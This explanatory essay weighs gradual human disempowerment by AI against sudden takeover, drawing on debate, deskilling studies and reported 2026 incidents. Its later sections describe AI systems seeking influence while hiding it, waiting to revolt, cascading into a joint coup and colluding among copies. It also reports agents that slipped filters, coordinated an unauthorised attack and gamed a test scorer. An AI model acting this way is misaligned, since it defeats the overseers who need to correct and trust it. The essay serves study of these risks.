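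Christiano's story takes about three years to go from a slightly strange world to one that people can't follow, though he guessed that the real transition would take between three and 30 years. He thought the story would be much scarier with a faster takeoff and significantly less scary with a slower one, because people would have more time to solve the problems. So if gradual disempowerment depends on misalignment, this is a reason to prefer a slow takeoff. For the story, he also assumed that alignment would be harder, and that society would handle AI more competently, than he actually expected.

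### The debate over the 2025 paper

Jan Kulveit followed the paper with a blog post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). He complained that critics keep moving the hard part of the problem elsewhere. When he says that people will lose their wages, they answer that the state will redistribute money, and when he explains why the state might stop caring, they turn to some other institution. A commenter compared this to specialists who each assume that the solution lies in a field they know less about. Critics can also give aligned AI as an answer of this kind. But one institution sometimes makes up for another's failure, so critics can fairly point to one if they explain why it would still work.

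A commenter on the paper's LessWrong announcement expected that AI would rarely tell serious lies, that societies would not give AI strong property rights before it was well aligned, and that there would be no global war. He argued that people would then still own the companies and choose their politicians. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed starving people instead of building golden statues for AI gods. He wanted one concrete story, plausible at each step, in which AI ended up with the power rather than shareholders or dictators.

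One of the paper's authors replied that none of these conditions had to fail completely. Companies do a lot of harm by optimising ruthlessly without lying outright. AI could gain authority in practice without legal rights, because competition rewards firms that let it decide. He added that he has little idea what the companies he owns shares in are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. If every company in an industry does something harmful to stay competitive, one executive can't end the harm by closing a department.

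The commenter was not persuaded, because modern companies still mostly enrich their shareholders, who seldom know what the companies do. The author's example of his own shares supports this point, since he can ignore the companies and still receive dividends. His stronger argument concerns harms that spread across an industry, but those already happen without disempowering everyone. The reply did not include the concrete story the commenter had asked for.

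In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to describe how such a loss could happen. In his story, companies know how to build honest AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems embarrass their makers. Governments want AI that justifies their rivalry with other states, and the companies come to believe that their own products are trustworthy. A few people, who own less than 1% of the world's wealth, still use honest AI and keep their share, but others treat their warnings as attacks.

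Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doesn't consider it a major threat. Companies have to make AI truthful where customers can check its answers, and that honesty might extend to questions they can't check. Employees would also want honest systems for their own use. He thinks partly aligned AI is a more plausible cause of gradual disempowerment, but doubts that AI would stay partly aligned. If it were aligned well enough to help with alignment research, millions of copies could improve its alignment further. If it were too misaligned to help, the danger would be closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

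### A citizen with a loyal adviser

The limits of intent alignment are easier to see in a hypothetical case. A citizen of a rich democracy used to be an accountant. Software now does her job, so she earns no wage and pays no income tax, and the army does not need her. She owns no shares and lives on $30,000 a year from the state. She also has a loyal and honest AI adviser that is as capable as the government's own systems.

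The adviser helps her most when she has a right but lacks the time or knowledge to use it. It can read a 900-page bill and tell her how it would affect her payments, or warn her that a news video is misleading. If an official wrongly stops her payments, it can write an appeal within minutes. It can also find 10,000 other people with the same problem and help them vote together. Davidson thinks that giving everyone an AI that represented their political interests could resolve many of the paper's worries about oversight of the state.

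But even a brilliant negotiator can't give her economic leverage. The government loses $15,000 a year when a worker who pays that much in tax emigrates, but it would save $30,000 a year if she left. A strike by people in her position would stop nothing. She has only her vote and whatever sympathy other people feel for her, and her vote keeps its value only while officials count it honestly and the army and police accept the result. Her adviser might detect fraud, but it can't make soldiers, or machines that have replaced them, enforce the result.

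Other people's advisers cancel some of the benefit of hers. If her landlord and insurer have equally good AI, hers stops them from outwitting her but doesn't give her an advantage over them. If she owns $10,000 in shares, her adviser could try to keep her small part of the economy through strategy-stealing, but if she owns none, it has nothing to invest.

She also depends on whoever runs the adviser. In a satirical comment from the debate, someone asks a wise and honest AI whether humanity is losing control. The AI says that it is, and that avoiding this would require massive reform of the government. It then explains that it can't legally help with anything that might destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead. A truly loyal adviser would help her, but a company or a state would have to allow it to exist, and would be most likely to resist it when it helped large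 numbers of people challenge that company or state.

### Losing influence to AI or to its owners

Suppose a thousand people own the companies whose AI does most of the world's work, and the AI obeys them perfectly. Those thousand people would still control the AI, but everyone else, including the former accountant, would have as little influence as if AI systems controlled everything themselves.

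Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end in this kind of concentrated power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He based the estimate on a couple of days' work and called his notes very rough, but his reasons are good. Unless AI can own property, its earnings go to the people who own it. If AI did earn wages, competition between cheap copies could push them down to the cost of running the copies, or governments could tax them heavily. Only dozens of people head the leading states and AI companies, and honest advisers could warn them about any plan that would make them lose power. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

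Davidson's argument is weaker if owners knowingly take risks to stay ahead. A participant in the debate imagined an aligned AI that offers to build a successor that will make its owner win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The AI is honest about the odds, and the owner accepts. After seven such successors, the chance that all of them were aligned would be 48%. An owner who refused could lose to one who accepted, which is the pressure that *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* emphasises. It is less certain than Davidson suggests that a few dozen people could agree to stop, since some of them may trust their rivals less than they trust their own AI.

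In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), a project summary posted by GideonF, David Manheim objected that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people now have, and that writers rarely define that control. A shareholder whose only real choice is whether to sell her shares loses little influence when AI starts running the company, but a worker who could strike loses a great deal, even if the AI obeys its owner. The same change can therefore look harmless or disastrous depending on whose influence people measure.

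The two outcomes also leave different chances of recovery. Human owners might share their wealth because of laws, elections or their own consciences, and their heirs might choose differently. If AI systems with other goals held the power, people would have nobody to persuade, unless the systems cared about them. Davidson suggests taxing AI and giving the money to every citizen, with a legal requirement to invest it and spend only the returns. At a 5% return, the former accountant would need $600,000 to replace her state payments. She would then own a share of the economy that her adviser could protect. But a government would have to build up these funds, and people like her could demand this much more easily while it still needed their work and taxes.

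## Why the process is hard to stop or reverse

If protection is easiest to win early, much depends on whether people act in time. They may never face a moment that obviously calls for action, and by the time they want to act, going back may cost too much. Either problem could occur without the other. For example, a society that could cheaply undo the changes might never see a reason to.

### Who could decide to stop

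Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it would not, and the test went ahead. If they had found that it would, a handful of people could have cancelled it, because they had a specific question, a deadline for answering it, and authority over the only project close to testing a bomb.

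In a fast takeoff inside one laboratory, a company could be about to train a system that might be able to overpower humanity. Its chief executive could cancel the training run, its board could overrule him, and a government that knew about the run could forbid it. They might have very little time and decide badly, but they would all know they were deciding whether to train the system.

In a gradual process, the equivalent decision is much harder to find. A hospital chain lets software schedule its nurses' shifts, a bank lets software approve small loans, and a ministry lets software answer appeals about benefits. None of these decisions disempowers anybody by itself. The bank's directors can take back loan approvals but have no say over the hospital. A finance minister could try to restrict all three systems, but she would have to explain what was wrong with each of them, and with thousands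 of similar ones, when most were working well.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that many people would have a vague sense that something had gone wrong, and that there might be large popular movements for reform, but that these would mostly be badly aimed. This seems plausible if nobody can identify the decision they want to reverse. For example, voters might win a ban on one unpopular company's chatbot while banks kept using the same loan software.

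Governments often pay for prevention only after a disaster. Christiano thought this might happen with AI too, because the size of the risk would be hard to estimate and the precautions might be expensive. But companies that are good at fixing small failures may never have the medium-sized one that would persuade a government to act.

People sometimes act on slow problems without waiting for a disaster. The gases that damage the ozone layer built up over decades, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their use. Scientists could measure the damage, fairly few companies made the gases, and substitutes were being developed. Delegation to AI is harder to control because nobody measures it well, almost any organisation can do it, and the obvious substitute is the human labour it replaced, which is more expensive.

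### How going back gets more expensive

In March 2019 hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay and ran many of its operations by hand. Some retired workers who remembered the old procedures came back to help. A company that had automated the same work a generation earlier might have had no retired workers who remembered how to do it.

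The US Naval Academy had a milder version of this problem. It stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006, because satellites had made the skill seem unnecessary, and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with the satellites. Merchant ships' officers had gone on learning the skill, so there were still teachers and textbooks. The academy took nine years to reverse its decision even though doing so was easy.

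The cost of giving work back to people can grow over time, as a hypothetical company shows. It hands AI a job that 100 trained people used to do and saves $2 million a year. The staff move to other work, 10% of those who still know the old job leave each year, and the company trains nobody to replace them. Training one replacement would cost $200,000, and the company wants to recover that money within five years.

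On the first day, the company would go back to human workers if the AI's mistakes cost it more than $2 million a year. After five years, only 59 of the original 100 workers are left. Replacing the other 41 would cost $8.2 million, or about $1.6 million a year spread over five years. The company would then go back only if the mistakes cost more than $3.6 million a year. That threshold rises to $4.6 million after ten years and $5.5 million after 20.

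The harm the company will tolerate nearly triples, but lost skills alone can never raise it above $6 million, because the company had only 100 people's skills to lose. The $2 million saving has no such limit, because it can grow whenever the AI improves. Lost skills therefore make going back slower and more expensive, while the growing advantage of AI over people could make it unaffordable.

Going back to human workers also takes time. If each expert can train two newcomers in two years, and the newcomers can then train others, 12 experts can rebuild a team of 100 in about four years. A single expert would need about ten. If no experts are left, the company has to find a teacher somewhere else, which is difficult if its competitors have automated the same job.

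Other organisations can make it even harder to return to human work. Customers may have come to expect a price within seconds, and a supplier's software may accept orders only from other software. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar possibility for the law. If AI systems drafted rules that suited machines better than people, citizens might need an AI to understand them. A government that wanted its officials to take over again would first have to simplify the law. At that point no firm or ministry could go back alone, even if it had kept all its skills.

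### Whether doctors lose skills

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this help after they had worked with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skills in its literature search.

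The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before their centres introduced the software and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors missed adenomas they would have caught a few months earlier.

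But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so a different mix of patients, or even the season, could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the doctors may have just been paying less attention.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at the start, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% without it again. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate was 36.3% without it again, but after adjustment for differences between patients, that was no better than where they began. Pedersen and colleagues concluded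 that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. After exposure to AI, the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss would be consistent with both results. The software also didn't help the experienced Norwegians, who may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final phase, too few to show much about them.

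Neither study can show whether a whole society would find it hard to go back. In both, doctors still held the instrument and made the decisions, and a hospital that switched off the software could go on treating patients the same day. A doctor whose attention has slipped can practise again. The loss would be more serious if medical schools stopped teaching the procedure and the last experienced doctors retired. That would take decades, and neither study could have detected it.

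### What conversations with AI reveal

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit.

Under a narrow definition of disempowerment, a person is disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, or if her judgements or actions don't reflect her own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since a sailor who can't navigate by the stars can still go where she wants with a satellite receiver.

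Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, an AI model rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user. The most common severe problem, found in about one conversation in 1,300, was a distorted view of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about one conversation in 5,600, people had acted on Claude's words in a way that did not reflect their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them.

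Users' ratings are the most direct evidence on whether people would want to go back. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than average. Their ratings were also unusually positive when they had adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings were below average when users had judged or acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. A company that looked only at customer satisfaction would have reason to fix the messages users regretted but not the false beliefs.

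The problem may be growing. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. Riskier topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. However, the rise may partly reflect which conversations users rate. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users may complain less, and personal conversations would then make up more of the ratings. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

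Even a perfect measurement of this kind would be weak evidence about people's influence over institutions. The former accountant with a loyal adviser could understand her situation, act on her own values and still have no power over the state that pays her. The study also does not compare these effects with life without AI, where friends, horoscopes and newspapers also confirm false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way personal disempowerment could affect society, though the conversations do not test it. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams do better but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it.

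### Why people might resist anyway

Jedlička doubts that society would stay passive for long. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He expects a similar conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence to it. He also expects this conflict to take different forms in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

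His most original idea is the "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by people expecting a technological upheaval. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of powerful AI could instead prevent what they predict, if they frighten people into organising against it. The literature on gradual disempowerment could contribute to this, but there is no guarantee that it will.

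The history is stronger evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Machine-breaking did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička accepts that its direct effects were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers have a contract that prevents studios from making them use AI, but they won it by refusing to work for 148 days, and the studios could not replace them. Gradual disempowerment would remove this kind of leverage, so resistance should work best early. A slow takeoff would help early resistance, because the soldiers and police sent to stop a protest would probably still be people.

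Jedlička does not claim that the resisters would win. He writes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. He gives no probabilities. His argument makes a smooth decline look less likely, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are better for people.

In 2021, Sammy Martin argued that a slow takeoff would end in disaster only if people kept failing to coordinate for years, even though they could see signs of trouble and still had chances to stop. In a fast takeoff, one bad decision may be enough. Martin thought history had no exact precedent for such a prolonged failure, though he considered the response to Covid-19 fairly close.

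How reassuring this is depends on whether the chance of stopping stays as high as it was at the start. Suppose a society has a 20% chance of stopping the process in the first year. That chance could stay at 20% every year, or it could fall steadily as people become more dependent on AI, halving every five years. The table gives the probability in each case that the society has still not stopped the process.

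| Time passed | Chance stays at 20% a year | Chance halves every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 33% | 43% |
| 10 years | 11% | 29% |
| 20 years | 1% | 21% |
| No time limit | 0% | 19% |

As Martin argues, a process that takes 20 years will almost certainly be stopped if the chance of stopping it each year stays the same. If that chance halves every five years, about one society in five never stops the process, and almost all the successes come in the first decade. The calculation also assumes that each year's chance is independent of the last. But governments that fail to agree because they distrust one another will probably fail again the next year for the same reason, so even the estimate with a constant chance is too optimistic.

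Martin concluded that a slower takeoff makes failures involving many AI systems less dangerous, but that it reduces the danger from a single misaligned system much more. If takeoff were slow enough, the total risk would therefore be smaller, and failures involving many systems would make up the larger part of it.

### What people did in 2026

Several reactions to AI in 2026 offer evidence both for and against the view that the process is hard to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

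Anthropic found that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got round a network filter during training on 20 September (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

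In each case someone had found a particular failure, and one company could respond by stopping work that it controlled. The companies' position was much like that of the physicists in 1945 and very different from the finance minister's. The pauses support Martin's view that warnings can lead to action, but they lasted only weeks and mostly affected AI development. OpenAI's September pause also covered some uses of its most capable models, but a bank that already let software approve its loans could generally keep doing so.

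In July, employees of AI companies wrote a letter that could put pressure on their employers but not bind them. Texas paused approvals of data centres, which could eventually make computing power scarcer, but Texan firms could still use AI that ran in existing data centres or in other states. Opposition to data centres is usually about electricity, water and land, so a pause like this can happen without an AI accident. People may therefore slow AI for reasons that have little to do with losing influence, as one would expect from Jedlička's account.

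On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. It followed a summer of incidents with misbehaving AI agents, and its controls are meant for the companies that build AI. They don't limit how many decisions a bank or ministry may hand to an AI that behaves as intended.

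Laws that restrict the use of AI moved in different directions. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, but in July the EU postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect the same month, and ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable some of their products (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, South China Morning Post, July 2026). Jedlička is right that countries differ, but Europe, which he thought might be better placed to cushion the shock, delayed its limits.

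### What could keep the process reversible

Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and learning how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems aligned with human interests.

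Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, barring AI systems from owning assets, or taxing AI revenue progressively and using some of the money to subsidise human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each one means forgoing something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more people gain by getting round the limit. If only some countries adopt the limits, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

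Rules that require human decisions would often be easy to evade. A law can require a person to approve every loan, but an employee who approves 500 loans in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Still, costly rules can last. Rich countries have kept bans on child labour for generations, even though the bans raised employers' costs, because voters support them and inspectors can recognise a child at a machine. An inspector would find it much harder to tell whether a manager had thought about a decision or merely signed it.

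A stopgap can also be worthwhile if it preserves the ability to go back. In the example of the company with 100 trained people, a rule that cut the annual loss of skills from 10% to 5% would leave 60 people still skilled after ten years instead of 35. Governments could ask hospitals, banks and ministries to work without AI for a few days each year, as some already practise for power cuts. The EU requires banks to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier, but a bank can meet that requirement by moving to another supplier's AI. Companies under competitive pressure also tend to cut the expense of paying people to keep skills they seldom use.

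Measuring human influence could give governments a clear point at which to act, which a gradual process otherwise lacks. Besides the economic figures, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed culture people still make, how complex legislation has become, and how large a role AI plays in courts and security forces. They also want research into thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence. A parliament could use such figures to commit itself early, for example by passing a tax on AI that takes effect if labour's share of income falls below 40%. The finance minister would then not have to persuade anyone that it was time to act.

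The post *dynamical models of ai governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues for an early-warning system for AI takeover. It says extreme action would be justified if takeover were really approaching, but that AI's benefits make such action expensive and controversial, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. It also says that a regulator able to halt all AI development would have enormous power. This would settle who could decide to stop, but anyone who captured the regulator would gain the same power.

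People who set a threshold can later change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). A law is harder to change than a company's policy, but a parliament under the same competitive pressure could repeal it.

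Efforts to strengthen people's influence depend less on anyone agreeing to hold back. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for their users' interests, better forecasting, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. These could start now and would help even if gradual disempowerment never happened. But they work by helping people steer institutions, so they do much less once institutions have stopped responding to people.

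The most ambitious proposal, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", is to align a whole civilisation of interacting people and AI systems. They admit that nobody yet has a compelling picture of how people could keep meaningful influence in a civilisation that includes very capable AI. Until someone has one, governments can slow the spread of delegation to AI, but they will find it hard to tell which uses they should eventually allow.

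## How a slow takeoff could still end in a sudden takeover

Gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover could be stages of one process, in which people lose the ability to resist over many years and then lose control within days or weeks. Those who claim that slow takeoff favours the first over the second are treating them as alternatives.

A slow AI takeoff could end in a sudden takeover through a disempowerment spiral, a feedback loop in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. Untreated HIV progresses this way. The virus destroys the immune cells that would fight it, often for years without serious symptoms, until an infection that a healthy person would survive kills the patient. A society that had lost skills to AI would likewise be less able to respond when a crisis came.

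### Good behaviour while it pays

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes how a slow takeoff could end in a sudden takeover by AI that seeks influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some may amount to pursuing influence for its own sake, as a company obsessed with growth does. A system that did this would also score well, because developers deploy high-scoring systems and deployment brings influence.

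Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while few goals match what its developers intend. But training improves systems in small steps, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

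A dishonest AI system would be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can catch a dishonest system only while they understand something it doesn't. Once AI outthinks human inspectors, other AI systems have to do the inspecting, and they could be dishonest too because they are trained in similar ways.

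For years, influence-seeking AI systems would behave much like good ones, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally, one would fail openly. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a police system might seize resources to stop officials from shutting it down. People would fix these failures while relying on AI for more and more, until society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. A system that had gained influence by pleasing its owners might then gain more by securing a place in whatever followed a collapse.

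Christiano expected the correlated automation failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because society would first lose the ability to recover when it was already weak. A few systems would react badly to the shock. Those failures would put other systems in situations their training hadn't covered, and frightened people would make mistakes too. The failure might look much like an ordinary breakdown, except that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

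In his quieter version, nothing collapses. Military leaders give an order and find that their largely automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but the response depends on similar systems and fails in the same way. An elite unit's refusal to obey helped defeat a coup in Moscow in 1991, but in this scenario the refusal is itself the coup. The leaders may have gradually lost control years earlier, as the army automated one function after another, and discover it suddenly when they give an order that the systems have a reason to ignore.

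### How a few failures could become many

Both versions depend on many AI systems turning against people at about the same time. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compared the situation to a human revolt. A system that misbehaves alone gains nothing, because other AI systems would oppose it or report it. But if enough others misbehave too, each may gain by joining in. Two situations can last. In one, every system behaves because it expects the others to. In the other, people have lost control and no system expects the others to oppose it.

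A hypothetical example shows how a slow takeoff could end in a sudden takeover. A country relies on 1,000 AI systems. Ten always misbehave. Another 90 would join a revolt once they saw 50 systems misbehaving, 300 more would join at 100, and the other 600 would join at 400. In a normal year, only the ten misbehave, and people repair them. If a cyberattack disables 39 of the last 600, 49 systems misbehave and no others join. If it disables 40, the count reaches 50, so the 90 join, then the 300, then the rest, until all 1,000 are misbehaving.

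If growing dependence halved the number each group was waiting for, an attack that disabled only 15 systems would be enough. These figures are invented, but the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same reasoning to explain why similar crowds sometimes riot and sometimes don't. A long period without trouble is therefore weak evidence that a society is safe.

Christiano put the probability of such outcomes in the tens of percent rather than calling them very likely, and he thought people would probably have coped if every deep-learning system had turned on them at the time of his talk. A cascade also isn't necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places under different conditions, so some might adapt even after a worldwide disaster. They argue that each step from a first failure to an irreversible outcome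 needs its own evidence. In Christiano's account, the AI systems left over from the collapse would have to prevent people from recovering, which is a further claim about those systems' abilities and goals.

### Copies of a few models

In the example, if the 600 most cautious systems came from a maker whose AI had no wish to revolt, the cascade would stop at 440. A cascade is less likely to stop this way if the systems are similar, and there are economic reasons to expect that they will be. Training a leading model costs far more than running a copy, so most organisations license one instead of training their own. A government that insists on its own model will probably use a method that has already worked, since a failed training run is very expensive. Developers also use existing models to help build new ones, which could pass a flaw from one generation to the next.

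Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it turn on people. If ten essential services run on the same model, there is a 5% chance that they all have the flaw. If each service runs on a different model and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one has the flaw rises to 40%, but the chance that at least half do is only about one in 16,000. Using different models therefore causes more small failures but far fewer large ones, and the small ones can warn people of the danger. Real models probably fall between these two cases, because their makers train them on similar text and copy one another's methods.

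Copies won't necessarily act together, though. A hospital and a bank could start with the same model and train it further on different work, which might change its goals as well as its skills. Even systems with identical goals can conflict if each pursues only its own task, just as identical twins can fight over an inheritance. And if the copied model is safe, the similarity between systems makes the whole economy safer.

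Research on collusion gives some support to this worry. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends mixing models from different providers, because copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without discussing it. It cites Keppo and colleagues, who found less collusion among language models when there were more of them and their algorithms varied. It also suggests bringing in new agents regularly, since a newcomer that hasn't learned the group's strategy can disrupt it. A bank could take both steps fairly easily with its own systems, but they would be much harder to take across an economy that depends on two or three suppliers.

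### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without their developer's permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated without authorisation and about 700 joined the attack. The other 500 or so may have objected to the attack or had no use for it.

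In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, when she had expected to find a few that had broken out separately. They often helped each other even when it did nothing for their own tasks, and several ended their own runs early so that the others could learn something. In the example of the 1,000 systems, each joins only when enough others have joined to make it worthwhile. Systems that accept a loss for the group might join much sooner.

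But the agents had a narrow goal. In a short summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An agent that wants a good score may lose interest once the test is over, whereas a takeover would need agents to share a goal that outlasts any single task. The data also come almost entirely from one week, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked.

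Cotra thinks the attack is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. Takeover would still depend on a more gradual process, in which the company hands more of its work to the compromised agents, and governments and armies come to depend on the systems those agents helped build. Only then might the agents be able to seize power by force. This is one investigator's judgement, and the attack is direct evidence only for the early part of that sequence.

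The incident reveals very little about how systems from different makers would behave together. OpenAI built both models that the investigators identified. One of its internal models was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The agents were also taking the same test, so they shared an interest in beating its scorer. Agents from rival companies might cooperate for similar reasons, or they might report one another.

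There is some evidence that AI models would be less inclined to help models from other families. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models' regard for one another is concentrated within their own family, though this does not establish how far such regard makes collusion easier. If such regard does make collusion easier, companies should be wary of using one copy of a model to check another's work, an established proposal for controlling AI. A rival's model might be a safer inspector, but few companies would want to show a competitor's product their unreleased systems.

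### A decisive lead despite slow progress

Many AI systems could also act as one if a single actor controlled the strongest of them. Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Kaj Sotala quotes this definition in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) and explains that writers linked the advantage to a fast takeoff because an AI could then gain it before anyone had time to correct its goals. In a slow takeoff, rivals would seem to have time to catch up.

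Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that one project could still pull far enough ahead to take over. He estimated that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology would probably have been enough to conquer the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads that long, and a company might keep its lead by hiding its discoveries.

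In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leading project has 150 secret ideas and its rivals discover 50 a year, the rivals need three years to catch up. If everyone's progress speeds up tenfold, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 1,500 secret ideas, a 30-year lead at the old pace. Leads in time therefore shrink as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces much of that progress itself.

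Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter added that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed, but he wasn't sure this would make up for the company's shrinking lead. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

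Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the government if it could gain control through lobbying and activism, perhaps after AI systems had taken control of the company. Until the last step, this would look a lot like gradual disempowerment. He also came to think that the most plausible catastrophe was a version of Christiano's correlated automation failure, in which powerful AI systems launch a coup together.

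### Why a hostile AI might prefer to wait

An AI that wanted power would have good reason not to erode human control openly. Many people already distrust AI, and a visible grab for influence could provoke them to act while they still could. The AI might do better to behave perfectly until a takeover was almost certain to succeed. Christiano argues that if people catch a system misbehaving and train it to stop, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct it afterwards. A takeover by such a system could follow years in which AI seemed to be working well.

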